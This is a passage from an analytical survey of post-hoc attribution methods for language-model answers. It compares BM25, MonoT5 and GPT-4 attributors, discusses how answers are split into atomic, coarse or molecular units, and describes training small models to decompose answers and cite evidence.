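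The claim about the method does not follow from this, and only an experiment can settle it. Sentences [2] and [3] of the drug trial report support the 40 percent claim because of what they mean, but that doesn't determine which program will find them most often. A crude signal can work well wherever it coincides with support. Sancheti and colleagues had already seen this when MonoT5, which scores relevance, beat their entailment system with one citation, even though entailment is closer to support.

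### How the language-model attributor worked

Ramu and colleagues compared BM25, GTR and MonoT5 with four language models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and the 70-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The Verifiability test set has 136 questions, with answers averaging 73 words. The QASPER test set has 599 questions, with answers averaging only 15 words. The language-model attributor worked as follows:

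1. GPT-4 splits the answer into information units, with the question and the whole answer in view.
2. BM25 ranks the document's sentences and keeps the top 100, so that the input fits within the models' limits.
3. The attributor receives the question, the answer, the information units and those 100 sentences. Its prompt asks for the sentences that support the units.
4. The attributor returns a list of zero, one or two sentences, copied exactly, with the most relevant first. If nothing supports the unit, it should return an empty list.
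5. Ramu and colleagues pool all the sentences returned and compare them, as a set, with the sentences that annotators marked.

The prompt mixes support with relevance. Its instructions are to find sentences that "support" the unit, return only "highly relevant" ones, and sort them by relevance. A sentence that contradicts the claim is highly relevant, so a model could reasonably include it under these instructions. The prompt also limits the output to two sentences, but its sample output has three. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 returned three sentences for an answer sentence that had not been split.

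The BM25 step matters more, because the experiment never tested grounding without retrieval. The filter usually removes a minority of the sentences in a Verifiability document, which averages 130, but about four-fifths of those in a QASPER document, which averages 517. It removes the sentences that share the fewest informative words with the query, and a model that reads for meaning should be better than word matching at finding these. In the drug trial report, sentence [3] had a BM25 score of zero. In a 500-sentence report, the filter would probably have removed it before GPT-4 received the text. Ramu and colleagues do not report how many of the correct sentences survived the filter, so we can't tell how much of the low recall on QASPER was due to GPT-4.

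The filter also removes context. If a sentence calls a drug "it" and the filter drops the sentence that names the drug, the model has to guess what "it" refers to, as a retriever would. The thesis is about inferring support from the whole document, but on QASPER the models received roughly a fifth of it.

The retrievers also had some context in the main comparison. They searched with the same information units as the language models, and the prompt for splitting the answer required units that made sense in relation to the question. For example, the unit containing "coat it with oil-based primer" kept the opening words "To paint cast iron". This makes the comparison fairer to retrieval than one that used raw answer sentences, but it also means that both methods had some context.

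### The scores

These are the results when every attributor received the information units that Ramu and colleagues' method produced. Other ways of splitting the answer gave different scores. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1.

| Attributor | Verifiability | QASPER |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, four sentences | 0.29 / 0.70 / 0.41 | 0.22 / 0.30 / 0.24 |
| GTR, four sentences | 0.29 / 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.22 / 0.31 / 0.26 |
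| MonoT5, one sentence | 0.72 / 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.46 / 0.20 / 0.28 |
| MonoT5, two sentences | 0.49 / 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.35 / 0.28 / 0.31 |
| MonoT5, four sentences | 0.30 / 0.75 / 0.43 | 0.25 / 0.35 / 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 / 0.79 / 0.42 | 0.22 / 0.32 / 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.28 / 0.77 / 0.41 | 0.22 / 0.31 / 0.26 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.23 / 0.77 / 0.36 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.23 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.22 / 0.74 / 0.34 | 0.18 / 0.25 / 0.21 |

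The F1 scores that Ramu and colleagues report don't support their claim that language models with their way of splitting answers achieve "state-of-the-art performance" on both datasets. MonoT5 has a higher F1 than GPT-4 on both, whether it returns one sentence, two or four. GPT-4 leads only in recall on Verifiability, where it found 79 percent of the marked sentences and MonoT5 with four sentences found 75 percent. On QASPER, MonoT5 with four sentences has higher precision and recall than GPT-4, so it would score higher however the two were weighted.

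The small gaps are weak evidence, because Ramu and colleagues give no margins of error and a difference of 0.01 on 136 questions could easily be due to chance. Their F1 scores also don't exactly match those of Sancheti and colleagues, even for the same retriever on the same data. Ramu and colleagues appear to take the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, while Sancheti and colleagues seem to average the F1 scores of individual answer sentences, which gives a slightly lower number.

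### Sets of different sizes

The largest gap on Verifiability, 0.62 for MonoT5 against 0.42 for GPT-4, compares a system that returned one sentence with a system that returned several. Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of correct sentences found, so recall divided by precision gives the number of sentences returned for each marked sentence. This is 0.79 / 0.29 = 2.7 for GPT-4 and 0.75 / 0.30 = 2.5 for MonoT5 with four sentences. GPT-4 therefore returned about 9 percent more sentences than MonoT5 did at its four-sentence setting, or between four and five for each answer sentence. This estimate is rough because the published figures are rounded averages, but it shows that the fair comparison is with MonoT5's four-sentence setting, where the two systems are practically tied.

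MonoT5 scores high with one sentence partly because its first choice is good and partly because that cut-off suits the dataset. On QASPER, where answers have an average of 3.65 marked sentences, MonoT5 does best with two.

Still, GPT-4 was supposed to decide for itself how many sentences to return. A retriever returns four sentences because that number was set in advance, while a model that judges support should stop once it has found the support. By this dataset's labels, GPT-4 returned too many sentences, so it failed at the task that was meant to distinguish grounding from ranking. The seriousness of that failure depends on whether the extra sentences really failed to support the answer.

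Comparing first choices would have been more informative. The prompt asked for the most relevant sentence first, so GPT-4's top sentence for each unit was available. But GPT-4 gave no scores, and without them there is no principled way to merge the lists for several units into one ranking. Ramu and colleagues pooled all the listed sentences instead, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4's best guess was better or worse than MonoT5's.

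### Correct sentences that nobody marked

Precision counts a returned sentence as wrong if annotators did not mark it, and annotators for both datasets were told to mark only a minimal set of evidence. For Verifiability, they copied the "minimal set of sentences" that supported their judgment. For QASPER, they were also told to prefer earlier paragraphs when several would serve equally well. Ramu and colleagues then kept only the QASPER evidence on which annotators largely agreed.

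Suppose the drug trial report ended with a fourth sentence: "In patients over 65, the drug cut mortality by 40 percent." An annotator looking for a minimal set would mark only [4]. An attributor that returned [2] and [3], which together support the claim, would score zero. One that returned all three would have a precision of one in three and an F1 of 0.5, although every sentence it returned was useful. Research papers repeat their main findings in the abstract, results and conclusion, so this must be common in QASPER.

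Agreement between annotators gives some idea of the problem's size. Dasigi and colleagues scored QASPER annotators against each other and found an evidence F1 of 71.6. They regard this as a lower bound on human performance, but it also indicates how often competent readers choose different evidence for the same question. Agreement was higher on Verifiability, where pairs of annotators agreed on at least 82 percent of judgments in a sample of 250 responses with three annotations each. But those judgments were mostly about whether a citation supports a statement, and two people can agree on that while copying different sentences.

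In document search, missing labels lower the scores of stronger systems more than those of weaker ones. Weller and colleagues tested Rank1 on a standard search benchmark, using a 0-to-100 score that rewards relevant passages near the top of the results. With the original labels, the larger MonoT5 scored 72.0 and the largest Rank1 model scored 66.0. Weller and colleagues then checked the top-ten passages that had no label or that counted as errors. With the corrected labels, Rank1 moved ahead, scoring 80.1 to MonoT5's 74.8. The exact margin calls for some caution because the team that built Rank1 also did the relabelling, but 18 percent of Rank1's top results had no label, compared with 9 percent of MonoT5's.

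Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, found the same pattern with four retrievers of increasing quality. They took cases where a retriever's top five documents included none of the marked ones and had a language model judge whether those five contained the answer. The model found the answer in 28 percent of these cases for the weakest retriever and 72 percent for the strongest. A lenient judge could inflate both figures, but the same model found the answer in only 4 percent of document sets taken from other conversations. Some of the unmarked documents that contained the answer were near-verbatim copies of marked ones.

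Missing labels may partly explain GPT-4's low precision. Annotators had marked 29 of every 100 sentences that GPT-4 returned on Verifiability as support. For GPT-4 to match the 0.72 precision of MonoT5's first choice, 43 of the other 71 would have to be real support that nobody marked, and MonoT5 would have to gain nothing from the same correction, which seems too much to expect. GPT-4 would need far fewer to pull clearly ahead of MonoT5 with four sentences, perhaps ten more than MonoT5 gained. That is quite plausible, but it remains a guess because nobody has reread the sentences that GPT-4 returned.

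### What the examples add

Ramu and colleagues also rely on worked examples. In one from Verifiability, the question is "paint cast iron", and the answer recommends applying an oil-based primer first to create a smooth surface and help the paint adhere. Annotators marked two sentences, the instruction to apply the primer and an explanation of what priming does. GPT-4 returned exactly those two. MonoT5 returned the instruction and a sentence about wiping small pieces of cast iron with a damp rag.

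The answer then adds that cast iron paint is available on Amazon, which nothing in the document supports. GPT-4 returned an empty list. MonoT5, which could not return an empty list, returned "Read on for our complete guide to painting cast iron easily at home".

The Amazon case shows a difference between the methods, but one case is not enough to establish how reliably GPT-4 returned an empty list when it should have.

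The primer case is weaker evidence for grounding than it looks. The sentence that MonoT5 missed says that priming "creates a smooth surface and will help the paint adhere", which is almost the wording of the answer. Finding it takes no inference from the wider document, and plain word matching might well have worked. MonoT5's mistake is odd, but it doesn't illustrate the problem that the thesis describes. A better example would be a sentence that shares little wording with the answer and has a pronoun to resolve, like [3] in the drug report, and that the language model found but the retriever missed.

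### What the experiment leaves open

On Verifiability, a language model given 100 preselected sentences attributed answers about as well as the best retriever when their lists were of similar length. On QASPER, it did slightly worse. These results don't support the claim about the method, but they don't refute it either, because the models never saw the full documents, the labels penalised correct extra sentences, and much of the evidence was easy to find by its wording.

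The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of context. GPT-4 and MonoT5 differ in size, training and output format as well as in how much they read. To test whether reading the sentences together helps, one would keep the model fixed and vary whether it sees one sentence at a time or all of them, and whether it sees the question. Ramu and colleagues did remove the question in one test, but from the step that splits the answer, not from the attributor. Their statement that language models attribute more accurately because they "consider question context" is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that they did not test.

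The models used in the experiment are now outdated. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for several versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The BM25 filter was necessary because models of that generation had limited input length. QASPER papers of about 500 sentences fit easily into the input of later models, so a new experiment could drop the filter and test the thesis as Ramu and colleagues stated it.

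## How much of an answer should be checked at a time?

An attributor looks for evidence for one piece of an answer at a time, so its designer has to decide how large the pieces should be. This choice matters for both retrievers and language models. A sentence that states two facts may need evidence from two places, and a system can easily stop after finding evidence for only one. If the pieces are too small, some may lack the words needed to check them.

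Suppose the answer about the drug trial also gives the trial's size: "The trial enrolled 412 patients, and the drug reduced mortality in older patients by 40 percent." The table compares several possible units to check, using the same BM25 settings as before.

| Unit | Sentences that support it | BM25's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | [1], [2] and [3] | [1] |
| "The drug reduced mortality" | None, and [2] denies it | [2] |
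| "The patients were older" | Unclear | [1] |
| "The fall was 40 percent" | Unclear | None |
| "The trial enrolled 412 patients" | [1] | [1] |
| "The drug reduced mortality in older patients by 40 percent" | [2] and [3] | [2] |

The whole sentence is too large a unit to check at once. It shares four content words with [1], so BM25 gives [1] a score of 2.24 and ranks the enrolment figure above anything about mortality. Language models can make a similar mistake when they judge support. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model tended to accept multi-part claims when the evidence supported only some of the parts.

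The next three units are too small. "The drug reduced mortality" leaves out the age group, and the document contradicts the claim without that detail. A correct answer then seems to contain an error. Nobody can check "The fall was 40 percent" without knowing what fell.

The last two units are about the right size. They don't help BM25 find [3], which still shares no content words with the claim, but they contain everything a careful reader needs to recognise [3] as evidence.

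### Atomic facts and coarse units

Many fact-checking systems split text into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey a single piece of information. The practice comes largely from FActScore, a 2023 method that scores a long text by the share of its atomic facts that a reference source supports. Ramu and colleagues object that FActScore splits each sentence separately, without considering the question or which parts need evidence. In their example, a five-sentence answer to the query "paint cast iron" opens by asking what the user wants and closes by offering more help. FActScore's method split this answer into 14 facts, including "The person is looking for information" and "This is a question".

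Their alternative, coarse-grained decomposition, gives GPT-4 the question and the whole answer. For the same answer, it produced four units, on cleaning the iron, removing rust or old paint, priming it and painting it. According to the prompt, good units are relevant and meaningful, break at conjunctions, and together convey the same information as the answer. Bad units repeat information, are not statements, or are irrelevant to the question. Language models often handle "do not" instructions badly, so GPT-4 writes a list of good units and a list of bad ones, and the system discards the bad list.

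The prompt illustrates this with a question about where the music video for "For You" was filmed. The good list divides a one-sentence answer into five units, two of which only name the singers. The bad list contains "The song is 'For You'" and "Liam Payne and Rita Ora were filmed". Five units is a fine division for one sentence, and the prompt uses the term "atomic facts" for both lists. The method differs from FActScore's more in its use of context and its attempt to filter out useless units than in the size of its units.

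The system saves some work by not splitting sentences that contain only nouns, pronouns and articles with at most one verb, such as "Alex is an engineer". This rule applied to 25 of 158 answer sentences in QASPER's development data and 22 of 184 in Verifiability's, and GPT-4 would not have split any of them. The rule would not cover the 40 percent claim, which has adjectives and prepositions, but a good decomposer should return that claim unchanged anyway.

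### Atomic facts made most attributors worse

Ramu and colleagues ran every attributor with each kind of unit. These are F1 scores, with one sentence returned by each retriever:

| Attributor and dataset | Whole sentences | Atomic facts | Coarse units, no bad list | Coarse units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, Verifiability | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| GTR, Verifiability | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
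| MonoT5, Verifiability | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, Verifiability | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| BM25, QASPER | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| GTR, QASPER | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| MonoT5, QASPER | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, QASPER | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

On the Verifiability dataset, every attributor performed worse when answers were split into atomic facts. Even GPT-4's recall fell, from 0.76 to 0.69, although checking more units might be expected to raise recall at the expense of precision. Ramu and colleagues suggest that splitting a sentence dilutes its information. For example, "The fall was 40 percent" leaves out what fell.

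BM25 lost by far the most, perhaps because of how the system merges results. It takes the best new sentence for each unit and sorts these sentences by score. BM25 scores for different fragments aren't comparable, so a sentence that shares many words with a useless fragment can rank first. GTR and MonoT5 score every pair on a fixed scale, which may be why they lost less.

Coarse units improved the retrievers' scores by only 0.01 or 0.02 on Verifiability, and on QASPER the retrievers did slightly better with whole sentences. The four language models gained more from coarse units, with increases of 0.03 or 0.04 on Verifiability and 0.10 to 0.12 on QASPER. Without the list of bad units, GPT-4 did no better on Verifiability than with whole sentences.

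Ramu and colleagues write that atomic facts performed poorly in all settings, but on QASPER atomic facts helped all four language models. The two-sentence limit on output may partly explain this, since more units give the model more chances to return evidence. GPT-4's precision on QASPER also rose with coarse units, from 0.18 to 0.22, so the limit can't explain the whole gain.

One QASPER answer lists ten tasks that a paper uses for evaluation. When GPT-4 was given the whole answer, it returned three sentences about training speed and results, none of which annotators had marked as evidence. When the answer was split into coarse units, it returned seven sentences, six of them marked. The seventh describes a task named in the answer, so it looks like evidence that the annotators missed. Splitting raised MonoT5's score for that same sentence from −0.043 to −0.021. If these scores are logarithms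 of probabilities, as is usual for MonoT5, the probability of relevance rose only from about 96 to 98 percent. The long list seems to have affected GPT-4's results much more than MonoT5's.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unit size, because the coarse method also uses the question, the full answer and a filter. In a preference study, three annotators each compared the two methods on 120 examples and preferred the coarse units in 80 percent of cases. But they judged the units by the instructions Ramu and colleagues had written for the coarse method, so the result mainly shows that GPT-4 followed those instructions.

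### Sentences that need no citation

Filtering worked less well than the cast iron example suggests. Ramu and colleagues counted 573 answer sentences in Verifiability that did not need attribution. With atomic facts, the system still attached evidence to 509 of them. Coarse units reduced this to 491 without the question and to 473, or 83 percent of the 573 sentences, with it.

Letting a decomposer decide what needs evidence is also risky. The prompt tells GPT-4 to keep only units "attributable to the grounded document", but GPT-4 receives only the question and answer, not the document. It has to guess which claims the document supports, and any claim it drops as unsupported is never checked.

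The count of 573 may have the same problem. It seems to include every sentence without marked evidence, which would group a greeting with the unsupported claim that cast iron paint is available on Amazon. Neither should receive a citation, but a reader needs a warning only about the paint claim. The decomposer did at least keep that claim.

### Making a piece stand alone

Decontextualisation, which Choi and colleagues applied to Wikipedia sentences, tries to restore a fragment's missing context by rewriting it to stand alone. For fact-checking, replacing pronouns may not be enough. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a generated biography that credits Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, with a medal at the European Athletics Championships. If "Ann Jansson won a medal" is checked alone, an article about another Ann Jansson could support it.

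The obvious remedy is to add details, but each detail is another claim that the evidence has to support. If the rewritten claim includes Jansson's date of birth, an article that confirms the medal but omits the date no longer supports the claim. Gunjal and Durrett therefore set two requirements:

1. Decontextuality: the rewritten claim must mean, on its own, what the original meant in context.
2. Minimality: among the rewrites that meet the first requirement, choose the one that the largest number of evidence documents fully support.

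They call a claim that meets both criteria a molecular fact. "The drug reduced mortality in older patients by 40 percent" would probably qualify if the report concerns only one drug. Changing "the drug" to "the drug tested on 412 patients" would disqualify it, because the claim would then need support from [1] as well.

To measure how often rewriting a claim adds too much detail, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and generated articles that left out one of the added details. Depending on the rewriting method, 1.7 to 9.6 percent of the claims had gained unnecessary details that could make a supported fact look unsupported. The rate per claim is low, but a biography can contain dozens of claims.

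They then tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. To count as correct, a checker had to reach the right verdict and, for supported claims, rely on the right person's page.

| Form of the claim | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on unsupported claims | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Simple rewriting | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
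| More restrained rewriting | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Context clearly helps here. The molecular method is not the most accurate overall, but it catches more unsupported claims and adds less clutter. In a manual check of 25 claims, 52 percent of its rewrites were minimal, compared with 16 percent for simple rewriting. Even so, the checker missed most of the unsupported claims. The test also focuses on shared names, which are a smaller problem when all the evidence comes from one document. In that case, pronouns and phrases such as "the second group" are more likely to cause trouble.

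The order of the steps also matters. In *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) resolve references while dividing an answer into sentences, and only then split the sentences into facts. In their example, a search for "It is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes" is useless until they replace "It" with "Mount Rainier". They then group the evidence by original sentence so that the reader doesn't have to reassemble it.

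### Letting the reader choose

A designer can also let the reader choose the unit, as Hirsch and colleagues do by having readers highlight the text they want to check. For each highlight, their system has to find the shortest source passages that fully support the highlighted fact. It first rewrites the highlight with Gunjal and Durrett's method, then looks for evidence in one of two ways.

The first method prompts GPT-4o to copy the supporting spans word for word. If a span doesn't occur in the source, the system looks for a close match and, failing that, retries the prompt up to five times. The second method matches by similarity, using hidden states, the vectors that a language model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). These vectors also reflect the surrounding text. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes the question, sources and answer together. The system then averages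 the vectors of the highlighted words, finds the most similar words in the sources, and returns the best-matching window of up to 30 tokens.

Hirsch and colleagues tested both on summaries of several news articles and on long answers to questions. They simulated highlights by extracting atomic facts and mapping them back to the words of the output. An entailment model then judged whether the evidence supported each rewritten fact:

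| Evidence given | Summary facts supported | Answer facts supported | Content words to read, summaries / answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sources | 84.5% | 71.0% | 1,682 / 4,637 |
| Spans chosen by GPT-4o | 49.7% | 65.4% | 32 / 38 |
| Spans chosen by hidden states | 13.1% | 18.0% | 28 / 25 |

Prompting did far better than hidden-state matching, even though both had the full context. This is some evidence that grounding works better than similarity, but GPT-4o is a much stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

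The spans are short enough to read in seconds, but they often omit something essential. Hirsch and colleagues themselves judged a small sample of 20 examples for each method and task. Whole sources supported 91.5 percent of the summary facts, while GPT-4o's spans supported only 39.0 percent. For question answering, the figures were 90.9 and 59.5 percent. The spans often left out the document's broader theme. For a summary sentence about contentious issues in the coming Supreme Court term, GPT-4o found passages about the issues but none that connected them to the Court. In the drug report, this would be like returning "deaths fell from 20 to 12 per hundred" without the age group or the name of the treatment.

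Some of the 61 percent of summary spans judged unsupported may still have pointed to the right place, because each span was judged without the headline and surrounding sentences that a reader sees after clicking through to it. When the entailment model judged facts without the added context, its support rate for GPT-4o's summary spans rose from 49.7 to 62.5 percent. But an interface that shows only the extracted words leaves out the surrounding text, and an automatic checker given only those words lacks it too. The size of the cited passage therefore involves a similar trade-off, and *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) finds that forcing models to cite single sentences can make attribution worse.

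### When splitting helps a checker

After finding evidence, a checker must still judge whether the evidence supports the claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested whether splitting claims into atomic facts makes that judgment easier when the source document is already at hand. Claims typically contained two to four facts, and a claim passed only if all of them did. Splitting left GPT-4's performance almost unchanged and multiplied the cost by two to four. The all-or-nothing rule may be one reason performance didn't improve. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of supported facts, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 19 percent of supported claims that contain four facts.

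Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. On claims from Wikipedia, atomic facts raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak checker, from 54.8 to 56.9 percent, where guessing would score 50. The stronger MiniCheck model fell from 80.0 to 71.1 percent. They explain the difference with a formula for the gain from splitting:

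> gain = A(k_d) × (1 − E) − A(k_o) × (1 − e)

A(k) is the checker's accuracy on a claim of complexity k, where k_o is the complexity of the original claim and k_d is that of its pieces. The error rate e comes from retrieving evidence once, while E combines the errors from splitting the claim and from retrieving evidence for every piece. As an invented example, suppose e is 0.05 and E is 0.15. A weak checker whose accuracy is 0.60 on the original claim and 0.75 on the pieces gains about 0.07 overall from splitting. A strong checker whose accuracy rises only from 0.90 to 0.93 loses about 0.06.

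Hu and colleagues did not measure E, so the formula can explain results but not predict them. It fits their other tests, in which splitting helped more with longer inputs and stopped helping when it produced too many pieces. The errors they found include lost causal links, vague references and altered meanings. Asking the decomposer to review and correct such errors raised the F1 of one system using atomic facts from 54 to 71 on ChatGPT answers. Newer decomposers may make fewer serious mistakes. *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 11 of 120 segments of veterinary answers, and correcting them hardly changed the scores.

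Splitting also works better when each piece comes with its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on complex rumours from Twitter. A language model had an F1 of 0.56 when judging whole claims, 0.59 when given the pieces with all the evidence repeated after each one, and 0.63 when each piece had only the evidence that annotators had selected for it.

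But in both split versions, the model also received the correct verdict on each piece. Without those verdicts, the version with matched evidence fell to 0.55, slightly below the score for whole claims. With the model's own predicted verdicts, it scored 0.60. Good post-hoc attribution could supply the matched evidence, but these results suggest that a checker also needs fairly reliable verdicts on the pieces before it can combine them.

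Some claims shouldn't be split. "A because B" can be false even if A and B are both true, and checking them separately will miss the error. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers to guarantee that splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth.

*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups related clauses of medical answers into "snippets", such as a test result with its normal range or a diagnosis with the findings behind it. This grouping turned 5,755 atomic claims into 2,524 snippets, but kept a false claim separate when true ones surrounded it, so that it would not go unnoticed. Across three datasets, checking snippets identified false statements as well as or better than checking atomic claims, with 24 to 73 percent fewer calls to the checker. The improvement was greatest for chains of causes and conditions, and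 it depended on long answers and strong checkers. These checkers relied on their own knowledge or on searches, so the benefit may differ when the evidence comes from a single document.

The best size therefore depends on the checker as well as the claim. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) uses the checker's confidence to adjust how finely a system splits the text, and Balasubramaniam and colleagues train the attributor to split text as part of its task.

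Splitting an answer into parts, however it is done, cannot reveal what the answer leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared judges that split an answer into claims with judges that assessed it as a whole. The judges that split answers were 0.5 to 3.25 percentage points more accurate when the wrong answers contradicted the reference text, but 7 to 16 points less accurate on one dataset, across four models, when the faulty answers were incomplete. The prompts explain some of this shortfall, since only the whole-answer prompt mentioned completeness. On the same dataset, splitting the reference text instead and checking whether the answer covered each part was 12.5 to 21 points more accurate than judging the answer as a whole.

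An answer that reports only the drug's benefit to older patients would pass, because the document supports every unit of it. To notice that the result for the full group is missing, a checker has to start from the document and determine what the answer should have included.

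## Do language models do better when evidence must be combined?

Some claims have no single supporting sentence in the source, even when the answer is split into smaller parts. This happens particularly with two kinds of answer.

A multi-hop answer combines facts from different places. Balasubramaniam and colleagues give the example of a question about who wrote the famous 1925 novel narrated by Nick Carraway. The answer is "F. Scott Fitzgerald". One source sentence says that Fitzgerald wrote *The Great Gatsby*, a famous 1925 novel, and another says that Nick Carraway narrated it. A reader needs the second sentence to know that the question is about *The Great Gatsby*, but that sentence shares no words with the answer. It shares words with the question, so a search that includes the question could find it. In longer chains, such a search can also fail, because a middle sentence may share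 words only with the sentences it connects.

An abstractive answer puts the source into new words. Suppose someone asks how the drug trial went, and the answer is "The trial had mixed results." Sentences [2] and [3] support this only together, since one reports no reduction in the full group and the other reports a fall in deaths among people over 65. BM25 scores both at zero and scores [1], which is about enrolment, at 0.56 because it contains the word "trial". Vectors may not help much either, because each sentence reports a clear result and the results are mixed only when taken together.

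### The lead grows with the number of sentences

The most direct measurement comes from the ranking test by Alt and colleagues, where similarity did badly on claims that needed several sentences. Language models did better on the same score, in which 1 is a perfect ranking:

| Ranking method | One sentence needed | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector similarity, one sentence at a time | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
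| ReasonRank-7B, all at once | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o, all at once | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o, one sentence at a time | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

When both methods choose one sentence at a time, GPT-4o's lead over similarity grows from 0.20 to 0.29 and then 0.33 as the evidence spreads out, although GPT-4o still gets much worse. It does better when it can see its earlier picks as it chooses each sentence, presumably because it can then look for what is missing.

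ReasonRank-7B is hard to classify as either retrieval or grounding. It is a fairly small language model trained to reorder search results, but it compares the candidates with one another. It ties with GPT-4o on two-sentence claims when each model ranks all the candidates in one pass. Combining evidence may therefore not require a very large model, though a retriever that scores each sentence separately looks like a poor choice.

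Alt and colleagues also tested o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, on half of the claims. It averaged 0.88, against 0.83 for GPT-4o. Reasoning did not always help. A reasoning version of the open model Qwen3 scored only 0.63, partly because it often discussed the sentences and then failed to name its next choice.

Finding evidence for these claims was easier than it would be in most real documents, because the candidate lists averaged between 13 and 42 sentences and the evidence sentences made sense on their own.

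### Attribution as a reasoning problem

Balasubramaniam and colleagues argue that the field treats post-hoc attribution as retrieval when it "is often a reasoning problem". This goes further than the thesis of Ramu and colleagues. To find the evidence for an answer such as "mixed results", a system has to read the answer in context, work out which facts would make it true, and then find each one.

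The DecompTune method gives a model the question, the documents, the answer so far and the part of the answer to check. In one pass, the model writes out its reasoning and then a list of information units, each with a sentence copied from the source. In the paper's example, the question is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and the answer is "Yes, both were American". The model lists two units, that Derrickson is an American director and that Wood is an American filmmaker, and cites a sentence for each.

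Ramu and colleagues had GPT-4 split the answer before giving it any of the document, so it could only divide what the answer said. DecompTune can write units that fit the source. For example, it could turn "mixed results" into "the drug did not reduce mortality overall" and "deaths fell among people over 65". Both are easy to match to the source, though neither appears in the answer in that form. But a model that writes units to fit the document may write some that the answer doesn't imply.

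Before training anything, Balasubramaniam and colleagues tested the idea by prompting GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. MuSiQue and HotpotQA contain multi-hop questions. These are the F1 scores:

| Prompt | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | QASPER | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite directly | 0.696 | 0.608 | 0.491 | 0.272 |
| Decompose, then cite | 0.802 | 0.751 | 0.478 | 0.402 |

Decomposing first helped on three datasets and made almost no difference on QASPER, where the score fell by 0.013. Coarse units had helped GPT-4 on QASPER in the experiment by Ramu and colleagues. Perhaps the newer model no longer benefits from decomposition on such short answers, but the two set-ups differ too much to tell.

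Balasubramaniam and colleagues attribute the difference solely to decomposition because both prompts called for step-by-step reasoning. But the decomposition prompt also includes the *Great Gatsby* example and an instruction to add missing details, such as the novel's name, so that each unit is easy to find. The direct prompt has neither. Some of the gain could come from the example or from decontextualisation.

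### Training a small model to do it

Two open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, were then trained to follow the same procedure. The training data, about 90,000 examples after processing, came from MuSiQue, HotpotQA, QASPER, Verifiability and LongCite (a set of long-document questions with sentence-level citations).

1. A language model lengthened the short documents in MuSiQue and HotpotQA to at least 500 words. It had to keep the original sentences and avoid repeating their information.
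2. An annotator model, which could be as small as Qwen2.5-14B, wrote the reasoning and the units, and matched each unit to one of the correct sentences. It received only the correct sentences, so it never had to search for them.
3. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce this reasoning, the units and the citations when given the full documents.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model produced eight outputs for each example. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes outputs more likely if they earn more reward than the others in their group.

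Three rewards, weighted equally, guided the last step. Let C be the citations that the model returns and G the correct ones:

> format = length of the longest well-formed stretch of output / length of the output
>
> validity = average, over the citations in C, of the similarity to the closest passage of equal length in the document
>
> accuracy = m / ( (1 − α) × |C| + α × |G| )

Here m is the total similarity between returned and correct citations under the best one-to-one pairing. If every returned citation is an exact copy of a correct one or completely different, m is the number of correct citations returned. Similarity depends on how many characters would have to change, so a citation with one wrong letter still earns most of its reward. When Balasubramaniam and colleagues left out the validity reward, the share of citations copied word for word dropped quickly.

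The parameter α sets the weight of recall in the accuracy reward, which equals F1 at α = 0.5. The final models used α = 0.75. For the 40 percent claim, whose correct set is [2] and [3], returning only [3] scores 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2) = 0.57. Returning all three sentences scores 2 / (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 2) = 0.89. Under F1 the scores would be 0.67 and 0.80, so the weighting penalizes a missing sentence more and an extra one less. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this weighting raised average recall from 0.554 to 0.621, while precision fell from 0.707 to 0.669.

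### What the scores show

These are F1 scores for exact matches with the correct sentences. The larger commercial models also decomposed the answer first.

| Attributor | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | QASPER | Verifiability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.330 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| Attention | 0.410 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.377 | 0.394 |
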